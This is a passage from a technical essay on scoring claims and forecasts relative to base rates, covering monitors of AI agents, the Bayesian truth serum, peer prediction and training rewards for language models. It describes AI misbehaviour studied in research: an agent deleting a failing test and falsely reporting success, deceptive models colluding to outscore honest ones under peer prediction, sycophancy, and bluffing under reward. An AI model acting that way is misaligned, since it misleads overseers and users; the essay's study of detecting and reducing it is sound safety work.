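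The hit rate and the false-alarm rate can also change when someone redefines the event. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson examined six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, both rates fell towards zero and the odds ratio rose towards infinity. Something similar could happen if a developer narrowed "misconduct" from breaking any instruction to deliberately deceiving a user. The monitor's task would be different and probably harder, and even a score that doesn't use the base rate could change.

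Ferro and Stephenson propose scoring how quickly skill disappears instead. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, one of their indices is

(ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*).

If the hit rate falls as a fixed power of the false-alarm rate, so that *H* = *Fᵏ*, the index equals (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*) however rare the event becomes. Random alarms have *k* = 1 and score zero. Finley scores 0.72 and the monitor of AI agents 0.96. The index is sensible for comparing detectors across definitions, but it gives reviewers even less indication than Peirce's score of how many false alarms to expect.

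### Alerts that fit almost any transcript

So far this section has treated an alert as a plain yes, but many monitors also explain what they found. An explanation such as "The agent may have gone beyond what its user intended" is true of a great many long transcripts, so it wouldn't help a reviewer find serious misconduct even if the agent had committed it.

Finley's critics also faced the problem of vague warnings. Murphy (1996) reports that Curtis proposed in 1887 that forecasters mark one area on the map each day, perhaps a 400-by-600-mile rectangle. Curtis saw that a larger area would contain more of the tornadoes but might be less useful, because it would alarm many more people for each person it helped. In 1891 Clayton complained that the usual methods marked a forecast as verified or not regardless of how vague it was.

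An evaluator could measure vagueness by comparing how well the explanation fits the flagged transcript with how well it fits random ones:

1. Hide the flagged transcript among 99 others.
2. Give a reader the explanation, and ask for the probability that each transcript is the one it describes.
3. Score the explanation as log₂(100*p*), where *p* is the probability the reader gave to the flagged transcript.

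This is the log-ratio score with a prior of 1 in 100. An explanation that fits all 100 transcripts equally well scores 0 bits. One that fits 60 of them equally well, including the flagged one, scores 0.74 bits. "The agent deleted a failing test and reported that all tests had passed" might fit only the flagged transcript and score the maximum of 6.6 bits. An explanation that leads the reader to the wrong transcript, leaving the flagged one with a probability of 0.1%, scores -3.3 bits.

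With random transcripts, though, a monitor could score well by naming irrelevant details. "The agent was building a weather app in Rust" may identify the transcript without mentioning any misconduct. The evaluator should therefore take the other 99 transcripts from agents that did the same task properly, so that details about the task fit all of them. An irrelevant detail unique to the flagged transcript, such as "the agent apologized in Latin", would still get a full score, so a reviewer must confirm that the alert describes real misconduct before the score counts.

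Specific explanations can also help reviewers decide what to read first. Suppose 60% of the monitor's correct alerts name a particular harmful action and quote the evidence, but only 2% of its false alerts do. A million transcripts would then produce about 254 alerts of this kind, of which 54 (21%) would be correct, compared with 0.9% of all alerts.

### Costs against bits

The obvious objection to all these scores is that alerts should be judged by their consequences, and bits don't measure how bad an event would be. The risk of a rare catastrophe can justify many false alarms. *Forecast verification* gives the example of airports, where forecasters may deliberately predict fog too often because the consequences of missing it are so serious. Peirce made the same point in 1884 with a simple formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may have been the first mathematical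 treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

Suppose missing a case of misconduct costs *C* times as much as responding to a false alarm. In a million transcripts, responding to the alerts avoids 90 misses and causes 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth doing if

90*C* > 9,999, or *C* > 111.

If *C* is high enough, it is also worth responding to the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. That would avoid another 10 misses and cause 989,901 more false alarms, so it pays if

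10*C* > 989,901, or *C* > 98,990.

If *C* is below 111, the developer should ignore the alerts. If it is above 98,990, the developer should investigate every transcript, and the monitor is useful only for deciding which to read first. The alerts change what the developer should do only when *C* is between these values. The upper limit is 891 times the lower one, which is the monitor's odds ratio, so a monitor with a higher odds ratio is useful over a wider range of costs. A developer needs to estimate its own costs to know whether it is in that range.

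Outside this range, the expected cost is the same however good the detector is. I think this is the right answer, though Gu and colleagues regard it as a flaw of cost analysis. If a miss is only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, improving this monitor slightly won't make its alerts worth answering.

They have a better objection, which is that nobody can estimate these costs reliably, so two evaluators can rank the same detectors differently. They prefer the share of uncertainty removed because it is objective. But every score that combines hits and false alarms sets a price for them, whether or not anybody chose it. For the monitor as it stands, one more case caught makes up for roughly this many more false alarms:

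| Score | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 |
| Heidke or equitable threat | 112 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 760 |
| Odds ratio | 1,100 |
| Peirce | 9,999 |

None of these limits on false alarms per caught case is based on the harm that misconduct would do. A developer whose agents might sabotage a power station should probably accept more than 9,999 false alarms to catch one case, while one worried about rude replies might accept fewer than 112. Even a rough estimate of the harm is a better basis for a monitor's threshold than a limit that happens to follow from a formula. Likelihood ratios are still needed to calculate how many cases each threshold would catch and how many false alarms it would raise.

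Each false alarm also does more harm as their number grows, as Gu and colleagues point out. Suppose reviewers who face 10,089 alerts skim them and recognize only a third of the real cases, or 30. A stricter setting that caught only 60% of the misconduct but flagged 0.05% of clean transcripts would give them about 560 alerts. If they read those carefully, they could find all 60 real cases among them. A developer who cared only about preventing misconduct, and not about reviewers' time, should then still choose the stricter setting, even though it flags fewer real cases.

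## Where the base rate comes from

A developer can count, at least roughly, how often its agents misbehave and use that as the base rate for its alerts. Most claims come with no such count, so evaluators have to choose among several reasonable baselines. Their choice can change the credit for a true claim by a factor of hundreds.

### One claim, four priors

A city has 16 candidates for mayor. A week before the election, a language model claims that the current mayor will win, and she does. The table gives the claim's surprisal under four priors, and the log-ratio score of a forecaster who gave her a 97% chance:

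| Prior | Chance that she wins | Surprisal | Score for a 97% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all 16 candidates equally likely | 6.25% | 4 bits | +3.96 bits |
| Frequency: how often sitting mayors win | 80% | 0.32 bits | +0.28 bits |
| Informed reader: a resident who follows the news | 95% | 0.074 bits | +0.03 bits |
| Market: the price on a prediction market | 99% | 0.0145 bits | −0.03 bits |

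The claim's score is about 276 times as high in the first row as in the last. The forecast scores much better than the uniform prior but slightly worse than the market.

All of these priors are valid. Each row shows how much a different person would learn from the claim: someone who has only seen the ballot paper, someone who knows how mayoral elections usually go, a well-informed resident, or a trader. The sensible choice is therefore the prior of the people who will use the output. That prior is easier to identify for a system that advises traders than for a chatbot, whose users might include both the trader and someone who has just moved to the city.

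The uniform prior still requires a choice, because it depends on how the evaluator lists the possibilities. If the list is "she wins" and "she loses", the prior is 50% and the claim scores 1 bit instead of 4. Levi's rule had the same problem with birthplaces.

As with Good's reward, the choice of prior doesn't affect the ranking when everyone answers the same questions. But it can reverse the ranking when systems choose which claims to make. Suppose a second model claims that turnout will exceed 60%, which also proves true. With a uniform prior over "yes" and "no", its claim earns 1 bit, a quarter of what the first model's claim earns. With market prices as the prior, and high turnout priced at 30%, it earns 1.74 bits, about 120 times as much as the first model's claim.

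### Choosing the reference class afterwards

Frequencies sound more objective, but somebody has to decide what to count. The mayor belongs to many groups at once:

| Reference class | Share who win | Surprisal of her win |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting mayors in the country | 80% | 0.32 bits |
| Sitting mayors in this city (3 of the last 5) | 60% | 0.74 bits |
| Sitting mayors during a recession | 50% | 1 bit |
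| Sitting mayors under investigation | 20% | 2.32 bits |

A developer who picks the reference class after the election can make the model's claim look seven times as informative, and can defend each choice. Hazen fairly criticized the broad class by pointing to Finley's "special days," but a critic could also have kept narrowing the class until Finley's forecasts showed no skill.

Narrow classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If only three mayors have been in this one's position and one of them won, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 90%. A common compromise is to add some extra cases that win at the broad class's rate. If the national rate is 80%, adding ten cases adds eight wins, and the estimate becomes (1 + 8)/(3 + 10), or 69%. The choice of ten is a judgement, so an evaluator should fix it, along with the classes, before seeing any outcomes.

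### Taking the base rate from the test

Clayton complained that Gilbert had taken his tornado frequency from the same months that Finley was forecasting. How much this matters depends on how many frequencies the evaluator takes. A single base rate fitted to a test's own outcomes gives the reference forecast an average advantage of about 0.72 bits over somebody who knew the true long-run rate. That is the total for the whole test, and it is about the same for 100 questions as for 10,000. (In natural logarithms, twice the advantage roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. Half a natural unit is 0.72 bits.)

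Separate base rates for 50 topics would give the reference about 36 bits of information. In a topic with only one question, the base rate is either 0% or 100%, so the reference forecast is always perfect. A skilled forecaster could easily score worse than this reference.

A larger problem is that the people who build a test decide how common the event is in it. If half the transcripts in a test of the monitor of AI agents contained misconduct, 98.9% of its alerts would be right, compared with 0.9% in use. Learning that a transcript contains misconduct would provide 1 bit of information in the test and 13.3 bits in use. Base rates for alerts should therefore come from records of real use.

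### Adding up related claims

Even with a good prior for each claim, an evaluator can go wrong by adding up the claims' surprisals. For example, a biography might say that a physicist won a Nobel Prize, gave a Nobel lecture and attended the Nobel banquet. If each is true of one physicist in 1,000, each claim carries about 10 bits, for a total of 30. That total would be right only if the three were independent, in which case one physicist in a billion would have done all of them.

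The correct total for claims *A*, *B* and *C* is

−log₂ P(*A*) − log₂ P(*B* given *A*) − log₂ P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

If 95% of laureates give the lecture, and 95% of those attend the banquet, the total is 9.97 + 0.07 + 0.07, or about 10.1 bits. The order of the claims affects how many bits each one gets but not the total. Removing claims that another claim implies, as Core does, may not help here, because a laureate can skip the banquet.

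Errors also come in groups. If the model confused the physicist with someone with the same name, that one mistake makes all three claims false. An evaluator who treats them as independent will overstate both how bad the error was and how precisely the test has measured the model's accuracy.

Language models seem well suited to estimating the probability of each claim given all the earlier ones, because they already estimate the probability of each word given the text before it. Nobody could work out the probability of every claim by hand.

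### Can a language model supply the prior?

Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, compared two ways of getting plausibility from a language model. They wanted sets of four sentences for psychology experiments, with the same event but a different person in each sentence. In one set, somebody catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible.

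The first method uses token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text. In the best version, the model Qwen3-30B read the description of the event, followed by "This person is a", and the researchers ranked the four people by how probable the model found each as the next words. The second method asks a model to judge the sentences. The table shows how many people each method put at the intended level, out of 30 per level:

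| | Clearly plausible | Somewhat plausible | Somewhat implausible | Clearly implausible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best token-probability method | 18 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 48% |
| Weakest judge (Qwen3-4B) | 27 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 58% |
| Strongest judge (GPT-5.1) | 28 | 9 | 17 | 28 | 68% |

Random ordering would get 25%. Model size doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows, since the weakest judge is a much smaller model than the one that supplied the token probabilities. One reason for the gap is that token probabilities depend on wording as well as plausibility. "Goalie" and "goalkeeper" split the probability for the same meaning, and a common word like "doctor" gets a high probability almost anywhere.

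The comparison may favor the judges. They were told to check a proposed level for each person by arguing for the levels above and below it, while the token-probability method had no such hint. The weakest judge's whole advantage also comes from the two extreme levels. Between those levels, it placed 14 people correctly, while the token-probability method placed 21.

Earlier evidence is mixed, as Baghel and colleagues explain. Kauf and colleagues found in 2024 that sentence probabilities were a more reliable guide to plausibility than the model's answers when asked directly. Also in 2024, Amouyal and colleagues found that even GPT-4's ratings weren't fine-grained enough to replace people's. An earlier study by Kauf's group found that models distinguished possible events from impossible ones more consistently than they distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

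These results suggest that model-estimated priors are good enough for filtering out platitudes but not for scoring claims in bits. A filter only has to recognize claims that are nearly certain, and even the weakest judge recognized 27 of the 30 clearly plausible sentences. Estimating a platitude at 97% instead of 99% is an error of 0.03 bits, but estimating a surprising claim at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 is an error of 6.6 bits. Ranking four people by plausibility is also easier than putting a number on each, and the STRIVE tests didn't check any numbers.

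A model's prior can also reflect more knowledge than readers have. A large model that has memorized a footballer's career will give a high probability to each true claim about it, so an accurate biography would score close to zero even though most readers would learn a lot from it. Using a better model would make this problem worse. The evaluator needs a model whose knowledge roughly matches the reader's, and must use the same version throughout because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

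### Prelec's truth serum

In surveys about opinions or private behaviour, there is no answer key either. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets its baseline from the respondents. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns

log₂(share who gave the answer / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions. Suppose 30% of people say that they have eaten snails, and the average prediction was 15%. Everyone who said "yes" earns log₂(0.30/0.15) = 1 bit. Everyone who said "no" loses 0.28 bits, because 70% gave that answer and people had predicted 85%.

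People expect to score better by answering honestly because they treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has eaten snails expects "yes" to be more common than other people predict, and the score rewards answers that are more common than predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If the true share is 30%, a person who predicted 15% loses about 0.10 bits, and a person who predicted 30% loses nothing.

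*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. The score heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize those, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever its user seems to believe. They gave the small model SmolLM3-3B true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The 64 responses served as the survey population, so the training needed no answer key.

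Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when the user's opinion was added. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion added rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers worked about as well. There was no benefit when training rewarded only surprisingly common answers and not accurate predictions. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once, but the main effect is too large to come from a lucky choice of questions.

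Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other scores that need no answer key. The two that reduced sycophancy gave higher rewards for rarer answers, and the other two did neither. They call this link between rewarding rarity and reducing sycophancy a conjecture, since it rests on four scores and one set of questions. It is still some evidence that a reward relative to a baseline can teach a model something that a reward for agreement doesn't.

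The truth serum rewards sincere answers even when they are false. If 30% of people sincerely believe a myth and others expected 15%, the believers earn one bit each. A language model scored this way likewise learns to report its own belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

### Predicting a peer's answer

Peer prediction, a broader family that includes the truth serum, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict someone else's answer to the same question. In one version, a source's answer earns

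log₂ P(peer's answer given the source's answer) − log₂ P(peer's answer).

This is the log-ratio score again, with the peer's answer in place of the truth.

Take a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and two models that each judge it correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the source says "true", the chance that the peer says "true" rises from 50% to 68%. The source earns log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 bits if the peer does say it and loses 0.64 bits otherwise. For a source that believes the claim is true, the options look like this:

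| Source's answer | Peer says "true" | Peer says "false" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.44 | −0.64 | +0.10 |
| "False" | −0.64 | +0.44 | −0.30 |
| "It is hard to say" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The empty answer scores exactly zero because it leaves the prediction of the peer's answer unchanged. Obvious answers score almost zero because they barely change it, so nobody has to write a list of platitudes. For example, if the question is whether Joe Biden is a human, and the chance of the peer saying "yes" is already 99.9%, the source can't score more than 0.0014 bits.

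In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) took the two probabilities from a third language model, which they call the expert. The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with the answers of two students, Alice and Bob, and then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measure the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, repeat this without Alice's answers, and take the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The expert's knowledge therefore acts as the prior.

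### Training with a tiny expert

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions on subjects from maths to law. The expert, which had only 135 million parameters, scored the answers. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

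This restored most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, other pairs came from a model's direct ratings of how good each answer was. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than ratings from either the same tiny model or a judge with 7 billion parameters.

They didn't train any larger models, but they used a 7-billion-parameter expert to score answers from Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models generally got higher scores. In separate tests with honest and deceptive participants, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

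A weak expert does better than a strong one, which seems odd. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert who can work out the answer alone has little use for the source's help. A weak expert relies on the source, so an honest answer helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. The same problem arises with an over-informed prior, which leaves little for an honest answer to add.

Strong experts can make the scores misleading. The correlation between the scores and whether each answer was correct was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones with the larger expert. An ordinary judge of the same size had a correlation of 0.24. The results also varied by subject. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56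 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore looks least reliable on general knowledge, which is the main subject of factuality tests and so the one where evaluators of long answers would most like to use it.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is good advice, but it means the evaluator still needs a small answer key.

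### Honesty as one equilibrium among several

The method is based on a theorem about incentives, which assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of honest answers is. Under that assumption, everyone answering honestly is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff.

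The proof relies on mutual information. When everyone is honest, a source's average score against a peer is the mutual information between their answers, which is 0.10 bits in the example. A source that lies or leaves something out replaces its answer with a function of it. The replacement can lose information about the peer's answer but can't add any.

No other equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but some can tie with it. If both models in the example always said the opposite of what they believed, and the expert knew it, their answers would predict each other just as well and would score the same 0.10 bits. Mytsyk and colleagues found the same tie in the truth serum. They argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up always reversing its answers, because any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower than using only one kind. Always saying "true" is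 also an equilibrium if everyone does it, but it scores zero.

The shared prior is a strong assumption, since models learn from different data. In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly the best policy for participants with different priors, if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Suppose there are four possible answers, the priors differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and one participant's answer changes the odds of another's by no more than the same factor. By their formula, about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts are then enough to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 natural units with 95% probability. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Fewer than 1,500 of each might also be enough, but the theorem does little to explain the experiment's success.

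Neither theorem covers participants who collude. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored above them. The method worked better with a smaller expert. The training experiment used a favourable setting in which three of the four participants were honest.

### When models share their mistakes

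Models can also agree on false answers without any intent to deceive. Suppose the two models in the example instead always give the same answer, perhaps because they were trained on the same web pages, and are right only 60% of the time. Each model's answer now predicts the other's perfectly, so each scores 1 bit per question. That is about ten times the score of the two independent models, which were right 80% of the time.

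The judges in STRIVE show that real models share errors. Baghel and colleagues tried 11 combinations of model and settings on the 30 "somewhat implausible" sentences, and all 11 got the same five wrong. A majority vote among the six best was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the best one alone. A panel of similar models is therefore a poor substitute for a panel of people, whether it supplies the prior or acts as the peers.

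Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, tried to reduce this risk by using judges built from different base models. They criticize an earlier method that rewarded one model for writing answers and another for agreeing with them, because the two models could settle on the same false answer. In their method, several judges label each answer right or wrong, and each judge's reward depends on how its labels relate to the other judges' labels. They report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods.

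The reward is computed from a table like Finley's. For two judges, let *a* be the number of answers both mark right, *d* the number both mark wrong, and *b* and *c* the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The reward uses *ad* − *bc*, which also appears in Heidke's score. A judge that marks every answer right makes two of the four counts zero, so it gets no reward however often the others agree with it. Two judges with the same misconception would still get a high reward, so protection against shared errors depends on how different the models are.

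### How many questions the judges must share

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), Aznag, Bowers and colleagues worked out the minimum number of questions two participants must both answer for a score of this kind to work. The score uses only their answers, with no predictions and no expert. It must average zero when the two sets of answers are unrelated, and neither participant may be able to raise that average by distorting their answers.

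With three or fewer shared questions, only a score that is always zero meets these conditions. With four or five questions that have two possible answers, the only useful score, apart from changes of scale, is based on *ad* − *bc*. Other scores become possible with six or more questions. If the number of questions is random, there is a score that needs fewer than three on average.

Four questions are enough for honest answers to score best on average, but the score is so noisy that they are far too few to tell a good judge from a bad one. In Chen and colleagues' method, the evaluator splits the questions into two batches, calculates *ad* − *bc* for each and multiplies the results. With four questions and two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the product is zero 92% of the time, positive 5.6% of the time and negative 2.4% of the time. Aznag and colleagues derive a version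 that uses the same answers more efficiently, and prove that no unbiased estimate of this score from a fixed number of questions has lower variance.

The average of the log-ratio score is ordinary mutual information, and no fixed number of answers gives an unbiased estimate of that. Scoring in bits therefore requires getting the probabilities from somewhere besides the answers. Prelec asked the respondents for them, and Qiu and colleagues took them from a small model.

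## What a model learns from each score

A score that gives too much credit to obvious claims can do more harm in training than in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, the developer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If obvious claims get high scores most reliably, the model may end up making few other claims.

### One claim, seven rewards

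Suppose a model is writing about a professional footballer and has room for one more claim. It has three candidates. For each one, *p* is the model's own probability that the claim is true, and *q* is the prior of a reader who knows only the man's job:

| Claim | *p* | *q* | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "He has played in his home country." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| Middling: "He is a central defender." | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.32 bits |
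| Specific: "He first played for his country in 2014." | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5.64 bits |

(The numbers are invented, and the comparison of rewards is an original calculation, not a result from a published training run.)

A reward for correctness alone averages *p*, so the model maximizes it by making the vague claim. A reward equal to the claim's surprisal when it is true, and zero when it is false, averages *p* log₂(1/*q*). This is 0.07, 1.86 and 2.26 bits for the three claims, so the model does best with the specific claim, which is false 60% of the time.

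This second reward also encourages blind guessing. If a model has no more information than the reader, then *p* = *q* and its average reward is *q* log₂(1/*q*). The slope of this is zero when ln *q* = −1, so the average reward peaks at 0.53 bits, for guesses with a prior of 1/e, or about 37%. A hundred independent guesses at this prior would earn about 53 bits, although about 63 would be false and the reader would learn nothing.

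A penalty *c* for false claims can make blind guesses worthless. It has to satisfy

*q* log₂(1/*q*) − (1 − *q*)*c* = 0, so *c* = *q* log₂(1/*q*) / (1 − *q*).

With this penalty, a model with belief *p* expects

log₂(1/*q*) × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*),

which is 0.06, 1.74 and 2.19 bits for the three claims. The specific claim still wins. Its penalty is only 0.12 bits, because a blind guesser would be wrong 49 times for each time they were right, and 49 small penalties are enough to cancel one large reward. A model that is right 40% of the time hardly notices them.

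The table compares these rewards with four others. Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because the units differ:

| Reward | Vague | Middling | Specific | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Vague |
| Surprisal, no penalty | 0.07 | 1.86 | 2.26 | Specific |
| Surprisal, penalty that cancels blind guessing | 0.06 | 1.74 | 2.19 | Specific |
| The same, minus 2 more bits if false | 0.04 | 1.34 | 0.99 | Middling |
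| Correctness minus the Brier score of a stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.16 | Vague |
| Log ratio of a stated probability to the prior | 0.04 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Specific |
| Brier gain of a stated probability over the prior | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.14 | Middling |

An added penalty for false claims favours the middling claim once the penalty exceeds about 1.1 bits. Above 8.7 bits, all three claims lose points on average, so the model should say nothing. The vague claim is never the best choice if the model can stay silent. The developer has to base the penalty on the harm a false claim would do, because the prior contains no information about harm.

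The last three rows assume that the model states its probability honestly, which is the best policy under each score once it has chosen a claim. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with proper scores for a stated confidence. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that adding a Brier term to the usual reward improves both accuracy and calibration. But an honest model's average combined reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the safest claim, so the model learns to state how sure it is but still has an incentive to choose obvious claims.

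The log ratio favours the specific claim by only a tenth of a bit, and the reader now sees "40%" next to it. Claiming 90% instead would cut the model's expected reward from 1.30 bits to 0.22. The Brier gain favours the middling claim. Two proper scores can therefore both reward honest probabilities but lead the model to make different claims.

### A safe payment against a risky one

The table treats *p* as fixed, but a model can get better at the claims it keeps making. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a choice of this kind. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a Python function has a bug. If the model answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input meant to make the function fail, and it earns *r* if the function does fail. When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*,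 while answering "buggy" earns *r* with probability *p*.

Comparing the average rewards suggests that the model should keep looking for bugs when *pr* is greater than *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and a reward for saying "I don't know" to grade-school maths problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run collapsed when *pr*/*b* was above 1, using the value of *p* measured before training.

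Honesty also survived in some runs slightly below the threshold. On one set of logic puzzles, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model had improved at proving its answers before it stopped attempting proofs. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start but no increase if the model improved. Honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs.

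This gives developers a reason to give larger rewards for difficult claims early in training, because a model that retreats to safe answers gets no practice at difficult ones. On a harder set of puzzles, training at a higher ratio and then cutting it to 0.92 left the model at least 67% honest in all three runs. When training used 0.92 from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps.

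Setting the reward too high also causes errors. With *pr*/*b* at 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs because they had learned to report bugs too often. In the footballer example, surprisal without a penalty rewards the specific claim about 31 times as much as the vague one. The tasks are too different to apply the same limit, but a ratio that high should worry a developer.

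### Baselines that cancel

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If *Rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, what matters is

*Rᵢ* − average of *R* over the group.

Now subtract a baseline *B* that depends only on the question and its outcome, such as the market price's score. Each reward falls by *B* and so does the average, which leaves

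(*Rᵢ* − *B*) − (average of *R* − *B*) = *Rᵢ* − average of *R*.

Suppose two forecasts give an event probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which are 0.06 better and worse than average. If the market price was 0.60, their gains over the market are 0.12 and 0, which are still 0.06 above and below average. Turtel and colleagues point out that the group average already acts as a baseline for each question. In methods that don't compare answers within a group, subtracting a baseline of this kind may make training less noisy without changing its average direction.

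Where base rates come from therefore matters much less for training forecasters than for evaluating them. The log ratio to a prior is the logarithmic score minus a number that is the same for every forecast of a given question, so a developer can train on the plain score and ignore the prior. The same is true of the gain over the market price that *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training forecasters, reports as an evaluation measure.

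The prior doesn't cancel when the model chooses its own claims. If one biography says the footballer has played in his home country and another says he is a central defender, the two claims have different priors, and any weight based on those priors changes which biography training favours. Someone who trains a model to write long answers therefore has to choose a prior for each claim, or a rule to use instead.

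Dividing by a baseline is riskier than subtracting it. Standard GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that this can change which probability the model should report. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. A small change in the forecast moves its Brier score by an amount proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The rewards are therefore less spread out when the event happens, and dividing by the spread gives those cases 7/3 times as much weight. The odds that training aims for become

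(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) = 49/9,

or a probability of about 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the target moves higher still. The logarithmic score gives the same figures.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic scores, whichever of the two was the reward. The model's top choice was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that the forecasts had become worse.

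### Training forecasters on proper scores

A reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one makes a model overconfident even when it never states a probability. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. Always choosing A gives the highest average reward, so training pushes the model's probability of choosing A towards 100%.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple correction, which is to subtract the probability with which the model made its choice. If the model chooses A with probability *p*, A now earns 0.6 − *p* on average and B earns 0.4 − (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.6. The two are equal only at *p* = 0.6, so that is where training stops. To see why this works for any number of options, let *cₐ* be 1 if option *a* is right and 0 otherwise, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change as the model's parameters change. The average training step is

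Σ *pₐ*(*cₐ* − *pₐ*)∇log *pₐ* = Σ (*cₐ* − *pₐ*)∇*pₐ* = −½∇Σ (*pₐ* − *cₐ*)²,

which is half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly. This baseline is the model's own probability for the option it chose, so unlike the market's score, it doesn't cancel.

Language-model forecasters usually write out a probability instead, and the developer scores that. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters. One version gave answers with no usable probability the worst possible score, 1, and another gave them 0.25, the score for saying 50%. Under the milder rule, an honest forecaster gains nothing by leaving out a probability, because its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability it would give, and this is never worse than 0.25. An overconfident forecaster's expected score can be worse than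 0.25, so it could gain by giving no usable answer.

Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five proper scores shows how much the choice matters in practice. On their 965 test questions, always forecasting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.204, which allows a skill score for each model:

| Trained on | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
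| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.19 | 5.7 points |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.19 | 4.3 points |
| A score focused on forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.15 | 9.5 points |
| Nothing (the original model) | 0.186 | 0.09 | 11.0 points |

The Brier and logarithmic rewards each doubled the original model's skill. The third score barely changes between forecasts of 5% and 15%, so it barely rewards the model for getting such forecasts right, even though most questions resolved "no". When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs three times each, the small gaps in overall performance varied from run to run.

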